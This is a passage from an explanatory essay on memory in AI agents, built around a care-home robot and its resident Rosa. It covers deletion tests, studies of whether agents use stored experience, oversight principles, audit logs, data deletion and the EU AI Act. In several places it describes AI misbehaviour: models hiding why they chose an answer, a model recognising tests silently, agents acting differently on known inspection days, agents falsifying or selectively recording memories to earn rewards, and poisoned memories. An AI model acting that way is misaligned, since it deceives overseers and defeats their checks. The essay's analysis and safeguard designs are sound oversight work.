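In about half of these cases, the agent first acted on the memory some steps after it arrived. A reviewer who looked only at the next action would have missed these cases.

The agent's success or failure is a poor guide to what its memory did. It solved about 73% of tasks with or without memory. It failed in 89 of the 383 attempts where a memory helped, and succeeded in 5 of the 16 where a memory did harm. In one attempt, a memory about a different bug led the agent to the wrong part of the program. After a test revealed the mistake, the agent fixed the right part. In another 71 attempts, the agent with memory solved a task that it had failed in all four attempts without memory, but the judge found a helpful use of memory in only six of the 71.

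Xu and colleagues say their verdicts don't show what would have happened without the memory. An agent that did what a memory suggested might have done the same thing anyway. The judge also counted an agent's statement that it had used a memory as evidence that it had, which is risky if agents sometimes give the wrong reasons for their actions.

### Deleting a memory and repeating the decision

The direct way to find out is to delete the memory and run the decision again. If M is everything in the memory, m is one fact and a is an action, the effect of m on a is:

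`P(a | M) − P(a | M without m)`

Everything else has to stay the same, including the observations, the instructions and the version of the model. The formula uses probabilities because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so comparing one run with the fact to one without it shows little. A few dozen runs are enough to detect a large effect, but to tell a probability of 0.90 from one of 0.85 takes about 350 runs with the fact and 350 without it for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

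Deleting one fact at a time can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a colleague had told the robot at 08:30 that Rosa had taken her pills, so the graph contained two facts pointing the same way:

| What the robot has in memory | Probability that it skips the reminder |
|---|---|
| Its own sighting and the colleague's report | 0.9 |
| Only the colleague's report | 0.9 |
| Only its own sighting | 0.9 |
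| Neither | 0.2 |

Each fact has an effect of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so someone who tested them separately would conclude that neither contributed to the missed reminder. Together they have an effect of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the robot would probably have reminded Rosa if it had lacked both.

The opposite problem arises when facts affect an action only in combination. The robot may withhold a tablet because Rosa is allergic to penicillin and the tablet contains penicillin. If it withholds the tablet with probability 0.9 when it has both facts and 0.2 otherwise, deleting either fact lowers that probability by 0.7. The two reductions add up to 1.4, twice the reduction from deleting both facts together.

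Some researchers use Shapley values, which average a fact's effect over every order in which the facts could have been added. Xu and colleagues mention a system called MemLens that approximates these values. In both of Rosa's examples, each fact gets a value of 0.35, so the total is correct. But the values are identical even though either fact was enough in the first example and both were necessary in the second. With two or three facts, reporting every combination is better. With ten there are 1,024 combinations, so a tester has to choose which groups to delete.

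A graph makes that choice easier. One query can find every fact about Rosa's pills that morning, and provenance links show which of them came from the same event. The tester can then delete the whole group. The test also has to cover copies outside the graph. If the original message or a summary still says that Rosa took her pills, the agent may retrieve that instead, and the deleted fact will seem to have had no effect.

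Changing a fact is often more informative than deleting it. If the tester replaces "took" with "refused" in every copy and the robot now reminds Rosa, the robot must have responded to the content of the entries. Changing a fact is also easier in a graph, where the relation is a separate field, than in a paragraph, which someone has to rewrite.

Even a careful test shows only what the robot tends to do in that situation. It can't prove which fact produced Tuesday's decision, although an effect of 0.7 would make the answer fairly clear.

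### Memories that never reach the model

Deletion tests have another blind spot when the agent doesn't retrieve the memory. In *Causal Memory Policy*, published in October 2026, Behnam and Wang split the effect of storing a memory into two parts:

`effect of storing m = chance of retrieving m × effect of m once retrieved`

If the robot retrieves Rosa's allergy in one out of ten relevant decisions, and retrieving it changes the robot's action 60% of the time, then storing the allergy changes the action in 6% of relevant decisions, on average. If the robot never retrieves the allergy, storing it has no effect, and a deletion test would give the same result for this vital fact as for a useless one.

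An agent's search often misses memories it needs. Behnam and Wang checked memories that the agent needed to answer benchmark questions, and the search never returned 54% of them on part of LongMemEval or 67% on LoCoMo. In Mem0, it missed 28%. Retrieving more entries isn't practical, because finding half of the missed memories in Mem0 would have meant retrieving 138 of its 291 entries each time.

They therefore randomised what the model received. They filled most of its six memory slots by ordinary search and reserved the rest for memories drawn from a pool. For example, with two reserved slots, 90 rounds and a pool of 32, each memory appears five or six times. They then compared the model's answers with and without each memory. Because chance decided when each memory appeared, a consistent difference in the answers is evidence that the memory caused it.

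This method was better at telling needed memories from unneeded ones than randomising the contents of the store. Its chance of scoring a needed memory above an unneeded one was 0.66, compared with 0.54 for randomising, which is little better than guessing. The two methods did equally well on memories that the search usually found, so the gain came from those it missed.

A memory's effect also varies between questions. When Behnam and Wang estimated the effect separately for each LoCoMo question, the figure rose to 0.78. But averages over past questions hardly predicted how much a memory would help with new ones. The nurse therefore needs a test of the decision she is asking about, because a general score for the memory's past usefulness is not enough.

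They also found that a fact often helps only in combination with others. The model answered about 20% of questions correctly when any memory it needed was missing, and 73% when it had them all. Adding one missing memory may therefore not change the answer, because another is still missing.

The researchers made sure that the pool included the needed memories, an advantage a real inspector wouldn't have. Three practical ways of choosing the pool missed nearly all of those memories. Randomly chosen memories could also lead a working robot to make worse decisions, so it would be safer to run the test on recorded situations.

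Adding a memory tests something different from deleting one. If the robot gave Rosa penicillin even though her allergy was in the graph, the log may show that it never retrieved the allergy. Rerunning the decision with the allergy included would show whether the failed search explains the mistake or the robot would have given her penicillin anyway.

Designers can also use such tests to choose memories. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) presents a system that estimates whether each candidate memory improves the answer and gives the model only those with a positive and stable effect. In its experiments, this stopped the model from adopting deliberately poisoned memories.

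### The Zhao study

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, reports the broadest of these experiments. It studies agents that improve by storing and reusing experience without changing the model's weights. Raw experience consists of step-by-step records of earlier successful attempts. Condensed experience consists of short lessons that a language model has drawn from successes and failures, such as advice to refine a search that keeps returning the wrong person.

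They tested four agent frameworks:

| Framework | Experience available | When the memory changes |
|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | Raw and condensed | Before the test only |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Raw and condensed | During the test |
| ReasoningBank | Condensed only | During the test |
| G-Memory, with several agents | Raw from two sources, and condensed | During the test |

The 13 models ranged from the small Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The nine environments covered household tasks in a text simulator, web browsing, shopping, mathematics and factual questions. The researchers didn't run every combination.

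They altered the experience in several ways and measured how often the agent still succeeded:

| Change | Raw | Condensed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the section altogether | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the heading but delete the content | Yes | Yes |
| Put the steps in random order | Yes | – |
| Substitute irrelevant material | Yes | Yes |
| Damage parts of the text | – | Yes |
| Replace the text with meaningless symbols | – | Yes |

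Agents depended heavily on raw experience in most tasks that involved acting. The clearest figures come from G-Memory on 134 household tasks:

| Model | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Replace curated example records with irrelevant ones | 78.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | Empty the agents' own records | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | Replace the lessons with symbols | 78.4% | 77.6% |
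| GPT-5.2 | Shuffle the steps in the agents' own records | 75.4% | 47.0% |

Qwen3-235B completed 41 fewer of the 134 tasks when given irrelevant records, and one fewer when its lessons were turned into symbols. Emptying the agents' own records led to nine fewer completed tasks, which could be due to chance.

Other models were similarly insensitive to changes in the lessons. Using ExpeL, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 53% of HotpotQA questions correctly with the original lessons and between 47% and 56% with altered ones. These runs used 100 questions, so they can't rule out a real effect of a few points. Larger Qwen3 models did better overall but were no more sensitive to the lessons, even though each model wrote its own and we would expect larger models to write better ones.

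One possible reason is that detailed records distract agents from the lessons. We can check this with ReasoningBank because it stores only lessons. When the researchers removed the lessons, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on all four groups of web tasks. But when they replaced them with irrelevant text or symbols, its success rate barely fell and sometimes rose slightly. The presence of text in that part of the prompt seems to have mattered more than its content.

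### Why the agents ignored the lessons

Zhao and colleagues propose three causes. The first is the quality of the lessons, which are often vague or don't fit the task. They examined web tasks in which the agent succeeded without lessons but failed with them. With Qwen3-32B, between 62% and 79% of these failures happened because a lesson distracted the agent from its goal. In the others, the agent relied on outdated assumptions about a web page or jumped to a conclusion without checking. Gemini 2.5 Flash made more of the latter two mistakes, and on map tasks half of its failures came from jumping to conclusions.

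The second proposed cause is that models favour the most immediate part of their input. The researchers used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how strongly each part of a prompt affects the output. In the Qwen3 models, the lessons had little effect at any layer and raw records had a moderate one, while the current attempt dominated the later layers. However, the researchers used a simplified version of the method and applied it only at the point just before the agent's final action. By then, the current attempt included the agent's first step, which a lesson might have shaped.

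The third is that models sometimes don't need the experience. On two sets of 100 factual questions, Qwen3-32B scored 62 and 48 with its original memory. After changes to either kind of experience, it scored 63 to 65 on the first set and 43 to 47 on the second. The model probably knew many of the answers from training.

The first cause doesn't fit well with the paper's main conclusion, because an agent that follows a lesson to the wrong page has used the lesson's content. Zhao and colleagues define faithfulness by changes in behaviour, but they mostly measure success rates. A lesson that helped with ten tasks and harmed ten others would appear to have no effect. Some of their damaged lessons were also still easy to understand because most of the words remained. The results show that the lessons' content added little to average success, but they are weaker evidence that it had little influence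 on what the agents did. Comparing the agents' actions step by step would be a better test of that influence.

### What transfers to a graph

Zhao and colleagues tested text summaries rather than a graph of dated facts. A tester could easily apply their method to Rosa's graph by shuffling the dates or substituting facts about another resident, but their results are harder to apply.

Like the lessons, a triple is short and often written by a language model. But "Rosa took her morning pills at 08:12" is as specific as a line in a raw record, so vagueness shouldn't be the same problem. The model also can't know from its training whether Rosa took her pills, so it has more reason to rely on the memory. General facts, such as "pills are usually in the cabinet", are closer to the lessons, and an agent may well ignore them.

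Of the three causes, the preference for immediate information is the most worrying for a graph memory. If the robot sees an empty pill cup, it might give that sight more weight than a retrieved fact that Rosa often tips her pills into the sink. The shuffling result also suggests that an agent could do badly if the software retrieves the right facts but passes them on without their dates or order.

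### When an agent cites its memory

An agent can also state which memory it used. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a user asks how much refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022. The agent writes that "Memory Item 3" advises against opening an order's details if the total is visible. It then reports a refund of $2,126.32, which the language model grading the task marks wrong. Without the lessons from memory, the agent opens an order's details and reports $365.42, which the grader marks right.

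The citation could be accurate, since the agent did open the details when it had no lessons. But the researchers removed all the lessons, not just the third, and they show only one run with lessons and one without. The grading is also doubtful, because the agent without lessons reported on order 170, which another example in the paper dates to May 2023, so its "correct" answer seems to concern the wrong year. To test the citation, someone would have to remove only the third lesson and repeat the task many times.

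Zhao and colleagues cite several 2025 studies from outside memory research on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached an answer or justifies the answer afterwards. In one of them, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints in questions and found that models often used a hint to choose their answer without mentioning it in their reasoning. A robot could likewise use a retrieved memory and leave it out of its explanation.

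Newer models may make this harder to detect. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model needs to write down its steps to reach an answer, those steps probably have something to do with the answer. We can be less sure of this as models need to write less.

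A stated reason is still useful because it suggests which memory to test first. Testing the cited memories can expose a false reason, but the tester should then delete some uncited memories to look for reasons the agent left out.

Sometimes there may be no single memory that explains an action. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found that experience from harmless tasks alone can make agents less safe in risky situations. They attribute this to the experience's focus on carrying out tasks. A person could read every record and find nothing wrong with any of them. Deleting one record might also change nothing, because the others could still produce the same behaviour, as with Rosa's two redundant facts. A tester would then have to remove the whole collection.

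### Reading the latent state

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also look for signs of a memory in its activations, which could help explain the missed reminder. Activations representing that Rosa had already taken her pills would support the nurse's suspicion, while activations representing that she was asleep would support the other explanation.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to turn a language model's activations into readable text. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, which a record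 of its inputs and outputs would not have shown.

The training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so a fluent description could still be wrong. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a different tool, the J++ lens, for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. In their tests, it found intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions, though they present the work as preliminary.

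Finding a concept in the activations doesn't prove that it affected the action, because the model may represent many things it doesn't use. Researchers can test for an effect by combining a readable memory with latent-state tools. They can choose a fact from the graph, look for it in the activations, then change the fact and see whether the activations and the action change with it. If both do, that is much stronger evidence that the robot acted on that fact than either result alone.

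A full account of how a model reaches its decisions still seems a long way off. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described moving away from that goal in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A year later, Lindsey announced a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Anthropic's monitoring already uses tools that translate activations into text, but the company doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

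These tools also need access to the model's activations, which a care home usually won't have if it rents the model through an online service. The care home could still ask the robot's supplier to replay Tuesday's recorded inputs with the pill entry changed, if the supplier has kept those inputs and the same version of the model.

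## Who should be able to read, change and delete the memory?

The robot's supplier needs a detailed record of Rosa's morning to replay Tuesday's decision about her pills. The nurse wants that record to be complete. Rosa may want parts of it deleted, and so may the care home or the supplier after an accident.

In 2025, DeChant argued that episodic memory could make agents safer or more dangerous, depending on how designers build it. He described the benefits and risks and proposed four principles. He acknowledged that many of the risks hadn't yet appeared in deployed systems, but researchers have since tested some of them.

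### The benefits

Memory could help people monitor an agent they can't watch all the time, such as a robot working far from its operator or a program that runs a power grid. This argument doesn't rely on any comparison with human memory, but monitoring does require a fairly complete record, and Mem0 stored only about 43% of the facts it should have. A memory with that many gaps could show that the robot entered Rosa's room, but a missing entry wouldn't show that it stayed out.

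DeChant also thinks memory could help people control agents. A government could read an agent's memory to check that nobody was using the agent for military purposes, perhaps as a condition of exporting it. This works only if the operator can't edit the memory before the inspection. People could also add or remove memories to influence what the agent does next. But agents often ignore the memories they retrieve, so someone would have to test whether each change worked. Explaining an agent's actions requires an accurate history, but the deletion experiments show that such a history isn't enough.

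A less obvious benefit is that an agent's own history is easier to keep from it than public knowledge. An agent with internet access can look up a dangerous fact that engineers have removed from its model's weights, but it can't look up what it did last Tuesday unless someone has published it. This seems right for a robot whose past sits in one store, but an office assistant also leaves traces in sent mail, calendars and shared files. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts task lists, permissions and outside commitments, as well as memories, among the things that carry an agent's past forward. Anyone who wants to keep an agent from knowing its history has to deal with all of these.

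### The risks

Keeping up a complicated lie for weeks, unlike simply denying something, requires remembering both what happened and what one told people. DeChant supports this argument with one experiment, in which GPT-4 was under pressure to act illegally in a simulation. It deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for writing out its reasoning. But the scratchpad held thoughts about the current task, not memories of earlier ones, so the experiment is weak evidence about episodic memory. An inspector could also use a readable memory to detect a lie. If the robot falsely tells the nurse that it reminded Rosa, the inspector could find that statement in its graph but no record of a reminder.

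Another risk is that the agent remembers things people want it to forget. DeChant worries about someone using a household robot to spy on the family, companies collecting data through robots they sell or rent, and governments searching robots' memories for signs of political dissent. Any detailed record of a home creates these risks, whether or not it resembles human memory.

The argument that memory makes agents unpredictable relies more on psychology. People seem to build plans from pieces of past episodes, and patients with damaged memory often struggle to imagine the future. DeChant suggests that agents might combine episodes in ways nobody expects. For example, a robot that saw its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour could later walk into the neighbour's flat to get some, because it didn't understand that the owner had asked first. Language models can plan without any episodic memory,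 so the comparison with people is weak evidence. DeChant also cites experiments in which examples in a prompt overrode a model's safety training. These are better evidence, because retrieved episodes could act like such examples. The later finding that experience from harmless tasks can make agents less safe supports his argument more directly.

Finally, memory could make an agent more aware of its own situation. If inspectors always test the robot on the first Monday of the month, a graph of dated facts makes the pattern easy to find, and the robot could behave differently on those days. DeChant argues that an agent without episodic memory can have only very limited awareness of this kind. That seems too strong, because a model can pick up clues to a test from the prompt alone, and Anthropic's researchers found a Claude model that believed it was being tested without saying so. Memory would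 probably still help an agent recognize tests. Researchers could check this by running the same agent with and without its memories of past inspections, and inspectors could remove the pattern by choosing their dates at random.

### Four principles, four systems

DeChant's principles are:

- People can interpret the memories, either directly or through reliable summaries and answers.
- Users can add and delete memories.
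- People can detach the memories from the rest of the system.
- The agent can't edit its memories.

The table applies them to the published designs of four systems, including the rule-based agent that Kim and colleagues built for the 49-room world:

| System | Can people interpret it? | Can users add and delete? | Is it detachable? | Is it safe from edits by the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based Room agent | Yes, as triples with dates and recall counts | Possible, fact by fact | Yes | No, the agent evicts facts and updates their qualifiers |
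| Amsterdam episodic Knowledge Graph | Yes, with a source for each claim | Users add claims by talking, but the 2022 version never deletes any | Yes | Mostly, since new claims don't replace old ones |
| Zep/Graphiti | Yes, with links to the original messages | Possible, and the links show which facts came from a message | Yes | No, a language model merges entities and gives facts end dates |
| REMem | Yes, as dated sentences and triples | Possible, but its links are often only to a whole stretch of conversation | Yes | Yes, while it answers questions, because its tools only search |

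All four do well on interpretation and detachment because they keep the graph outside the model, but a text log would do equally well. The other two principles are harder to satisfy together. The Amsterdam graph protects old claims by never deleting them, which doesn't help Rosa if she wants the robot to forget something. REMem avoids edits only because it builds its whole graph beforehand, which a working robot can't do.

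"Possible" in the table means someone with access to the database could do it. Rosa would also need a way to find the facts about her and ask for their removal.

It is also unclear who counts as a user. DeChant wants users to have "complete control" over an agent's memories, but Rosa, the nurse and the care home all use the robot. If the care home had complete control, it could delete the evidence of a missed dose. An operator misusing an agent could likewise hide the misuse from the authorities, which would defeat the benefit of control that DeChant describes.

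### Should an agent edit its own memory?

DeChant's main reason for the fourth principle is that an agent might tamper with its memory to earn rewards. If the robot were rewarded for each dose that its memory shows Rosa took, it could earn more by recording doses she never took than by reminding her. A more ordinary reason for the principle is that models can damage useful memories by rewriting them, as happened in the coding and puzzle experiments.

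He sees some tension with the second principle, because a memory that people can edit easily may be easy for the agent to edit too. Access permissions can resolve much of this tension by giving the nurse's account rights that the robot's account lacks. The fourth principle is harder to reconcile with the maintenance an agent's memory needs. If the graph has separate nodes for "Rosa" and "Mrs Alvarez", something has to join them. The robot also has to correct mistakes and make room for new facts.

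Even if an agent can't edit its memories later, it can still choose what to record. DeChant accepts that an agent has to edit its memories as it creates them. The 49-room agent learned from its rewards which facts were useful, so it dropped most of what it saw. It had no reason to mislead anyone, but a robot rewarded for recorded doses could learn to leave out Rosa's refusals without changing a stored memory. To prevent this, the system would have to save the robot's observations before the robot decides what to remember.

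Append-only storage solves part of the problem. To join the two nodes, the robot adds a statement that Rosa and Mrs Alvarez are the same person, and a nurse who disagrees can withdraw it. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes Kumiho, a system that keeps every revision of a memory unchanged and uses movable tags to mark the current one. Normal searches skip outdated revisions. The robot could still mislead people by moving the tags, so the system would have to record those changes too.

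A separate audit copy goes further. The software sends every observation, search and change to a second store, which the robot can't read or alter. The robot can then merge and forget facts in its working memory without destroying the evidence. One reasonable way to divide the rights would be:

| Who | Working memory | Audit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Read, add, merge and forget | No access |
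| Recording software | Read | Add only |
| Rosa | Read and delete what concerns her | Read what concerns her and request deletion |
| Nurse | Read what care requires, and add corrections | No routine access |
| Independent investigator | Read | Read |

The care home and the supplier mustn't be able to alter the audit copy unnoticed either. A common safeguard is to give each entry a short code computed from its contents and the previous entry's code. If someone changes an old entry, the later codes no longer match. An outside body has to hold a recent code, or the care home could recompute them all.

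None of this guarantees that the entries are true. Outsiders can also plant false memories, and Ding and colleagues point out that these may affect the agent long after the attacker has gone.

An audit copy reduces privacy because it keeps information the robot no longer has and gives thieves a second target. The care home should therefore limit what it stores in the copy and for how long.

### Deleting one of Rosa's conversations

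Suppose Rosa tells the robot on Tuesday that she has been crying at night since her sister died. On Wednesday she asks it to forget the conversation. By then the robot's software has used it in several places:

| Record | Where it came from | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday's conversation | Rosa | Delete |
| (Rosa, cried, at night) | Tuesday's conversation | Delete |
| (Rosa, is, depressed) | Inferred from Tuesday's conversation | Delete |
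| (Rosa, sleeps, badly) | Tuesday's conversation and two reports from night staff | Check whether the reports are enough to support it |
| Weekly summary | Tuesday's conversation and nine others | Rewrite from the other nine |
| (Rosa, took, morning pills) | Tuesday's camera images | Keep |

If the software deletes only the conversation, the robot will still treat Rosa as depressed, because it stored that conclusion as a separate general fact. She may never have used the word "depressed", so a search for what she said could miss this fact. Without provenance links, nobody can tell that it came from the conversation she wanted deleted.

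This is especially difficult for semantic memory, which in Tulving's original account keeps no record of how its contents were acquired. For example, if someone deletes one of the sightings behind the 2023 Room agent's entry (laptop, AtLocation, desk, 3), the count should fall from three to two, but the entry doesn't show which sightings contributed to it.

Each attribute also needs its own link to the messages it came from. An and Gentile link only entities to their sources, so if many messages mention Rosa, the links to her node don't show which of them supplied a particular attribute. After deleting one of those messages, the care home would have to leave the attribute in place, delete too much, or extract everything again from the remaining messages.

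Commercial assistants have also kept information that users tried to delete. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks ChatGPT to forget a fact, but ChatGPT mentions it in the next exchange. In another, a user removes a fact from Copilot's saved memories, but Copilot refers to it again because it is still in the chat history. Gemini lets users delete individual prompts, but its earlier replies can still contain the information. These examples don't show how often such failures happen.

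Ohrimenko's solution, DeLLM, records which earlier messages the model could see when it wrote each reply. If someone deletes message *m*, the system also deletes everything that depends on it:

`Dep(m) = m, plus Dep(r) for every reply r written with m in view`

In one example, a user says in message 1 that they live in Paris. The model received message 1 as input when it wrote replies 2, 4 and 8, so deleting message 1 means deleting those replies too. This rule can delete far too much. If the model always receives the previous exchange, every reply depends on the one before it, and deleting the first message deletes the whole conversation. DeLLM therefore gives the model at most five closely related earlier messages.

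Ohrimenko tested this with 100 fictional people. After being asked to forget one fact about each person, GPT-5-nano with an ordinary memory still correctly answered 98.5% of questions about those facts. With DeLLM it answered 2.5%, close to the 1.7% it got with no memory, and it still answered every question about the remaining facts. In tests without deletion, showing the model fewer messages lowered its accuracy from 76% to 69% on shorter conversations but raised it from 82% to 84% on longer ones.

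Searching for similar messages and deleting them is a poor substitute for DeLLM. In a smaller test with 20 of these people and GPT-4.1-nano, this method had to delete so much to match DeLLM's deletion rate that accuracy on the facts people wanted to keep fell to about 26%.

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested deletion by comparing an agent that had received a secret code with one that never had. After the original record was deleted but a summary was left in place, one direct question recovered the code in 68% of 200 cases and 64% of another 200. The agent that had never received the code never produced it. Since the summary was an exact copy of the original text, this mainly shows that deleting one copy leaves the other. A harder test stored the three parts of each code in separate records, with a known rule for combining them, and three models rebuilt between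 62% and 99% of the codes. When the software followed complete provenance links and removed or rebuilt everything derived from the deleted record, no model recovered a code.

The researchers also found that a deletion test can give false reassurance. With one reply format, two of the models scored zero because the scoring program wasn't checking the field that contained the secret, which appeared in about three-quarters of their replies to one set of questions. The nurse therefore shouldn't take the robot's failure to answer a question as proof that it has forgotten.

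### What can survive deletion

Some systems only mark a memory as removed, so that the model no longer receives it. That may be enough if Rosa just wants the robot to stop bringing up her sister, but it doesn't protect her from someone who can read the database. Even erasing the memory from the database can leave copies in search indexes and backups.

*Forget the Lineage* (2026) proposes encrypting each memory with a key that depends on the keys of its sources. Destroying the key to Tuesday's conversation then makes everything derived from it unreadable, including old copies. In an experiment with 35 secrets, an attacker with all the files and current keys recovered every secret after ordinary deletion, 22 when the keys didn't depend on one another, and none with the linked keys. The weekly summary's old key would also be gone, so the system would have to rebuild the summary from the other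 nine conversations. The same method could work for an audit copy, where an investigator would still see that an entry had existed on Tuesday but couldn't read it.

Provenance links can't find information that people could work out from memories with other sources. If Rosa deletes the conversation about her sister, the graph may still contain a funeral from her calendar and a delivery of sympathy cards. *MemCut* (2026) tests this with 456 private facts in 15 long, invented histories. Combining evidence that didn't depend on the original disclosure recovered 96–99% of the facts, while the best single piece recovered none. The researchers planted this evidence, so much less may be recoverable from ordinary histories. Still, Rosa could review a list of related memories and choose what else to delete.

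If the supplier has trained a model on Rosa's conversations, deleting the graph doesn't change the model's weights. The dependable way to remove her data's influence is to retrain the model, or the affected part of it, without her data, which is expensive. Faster methods adjust the weights to reduce that influence, but Ohrimenko cites studies in which people could still extract the information that was meant to be removed. DeChant's third principle therefore holds only if the memories aren't used for training. A supplier that does train on them should record which conversations it used for each model version, so that it can identify the versions trained on Rosa's data.

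### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it once it is in use. The Act lists minimum contents for the logs, such as the start and end of each use and the people who checked the results, only for remote biometric identification.

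These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two starting dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists as high-risk (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are high-risk under EU product-safety laws (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private care home could therefore use an older robot for years without the required logs.

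Rosa's robot may not count as high-risk, depending partly on what its supplier sells it for. Under the regulation's preamble, an AI system doesn't perform a safety function if it is intended only for user assistance or convenience, which might describe a simple pill reminder. The robot could count as high-risk if it is a medical device that requires independent assessment.

If the rules do apply, the robot's working memory probably wouldn't satisfy them by itself. It keeps what helps the robot, and may have no entry for a sensor failure, a software update or a nurse overriding a decision. It may also delete records too soon. Suppliers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, according to Mishcon's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, which reproduces the Act's text. The European Commission's *Article 26* summary gives the same minimum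 for organisations that use the systems. Article 12 doesn't rule out a graph, so an audit copy in that form could be suitable if it recorded these events automatically and kept them long enough.

The details are still uncertain. According to the German engineering association VDE, the draft European standard EN 18229-1 covers how to choose which events to log, including changes in sensor values, users and surroundings. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither this standard nor the related international one was final. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors aren't enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from confusion about who was responsible for what. That would matter if the nurse thought the robot was giving Rosa her reminders while the robot was leaving them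 to the nurse. But Article 12 doesn't explicitly mention responsibilities, so regulators might accept logs that don't record them.

Deletion requests can also conflict with the duty to keep logs. Other EU law, particularly on personal data, can override Article 19. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions such as when the law requires an organisation to keep it. Designers can reduce the conflict by having the log refer to memories by number and storing their contents separately. The care home could then delete what Rosa said about her sister and still keep a record of when the robot retrieved it. But nobody could later check whether her words had influenced what the robot did.
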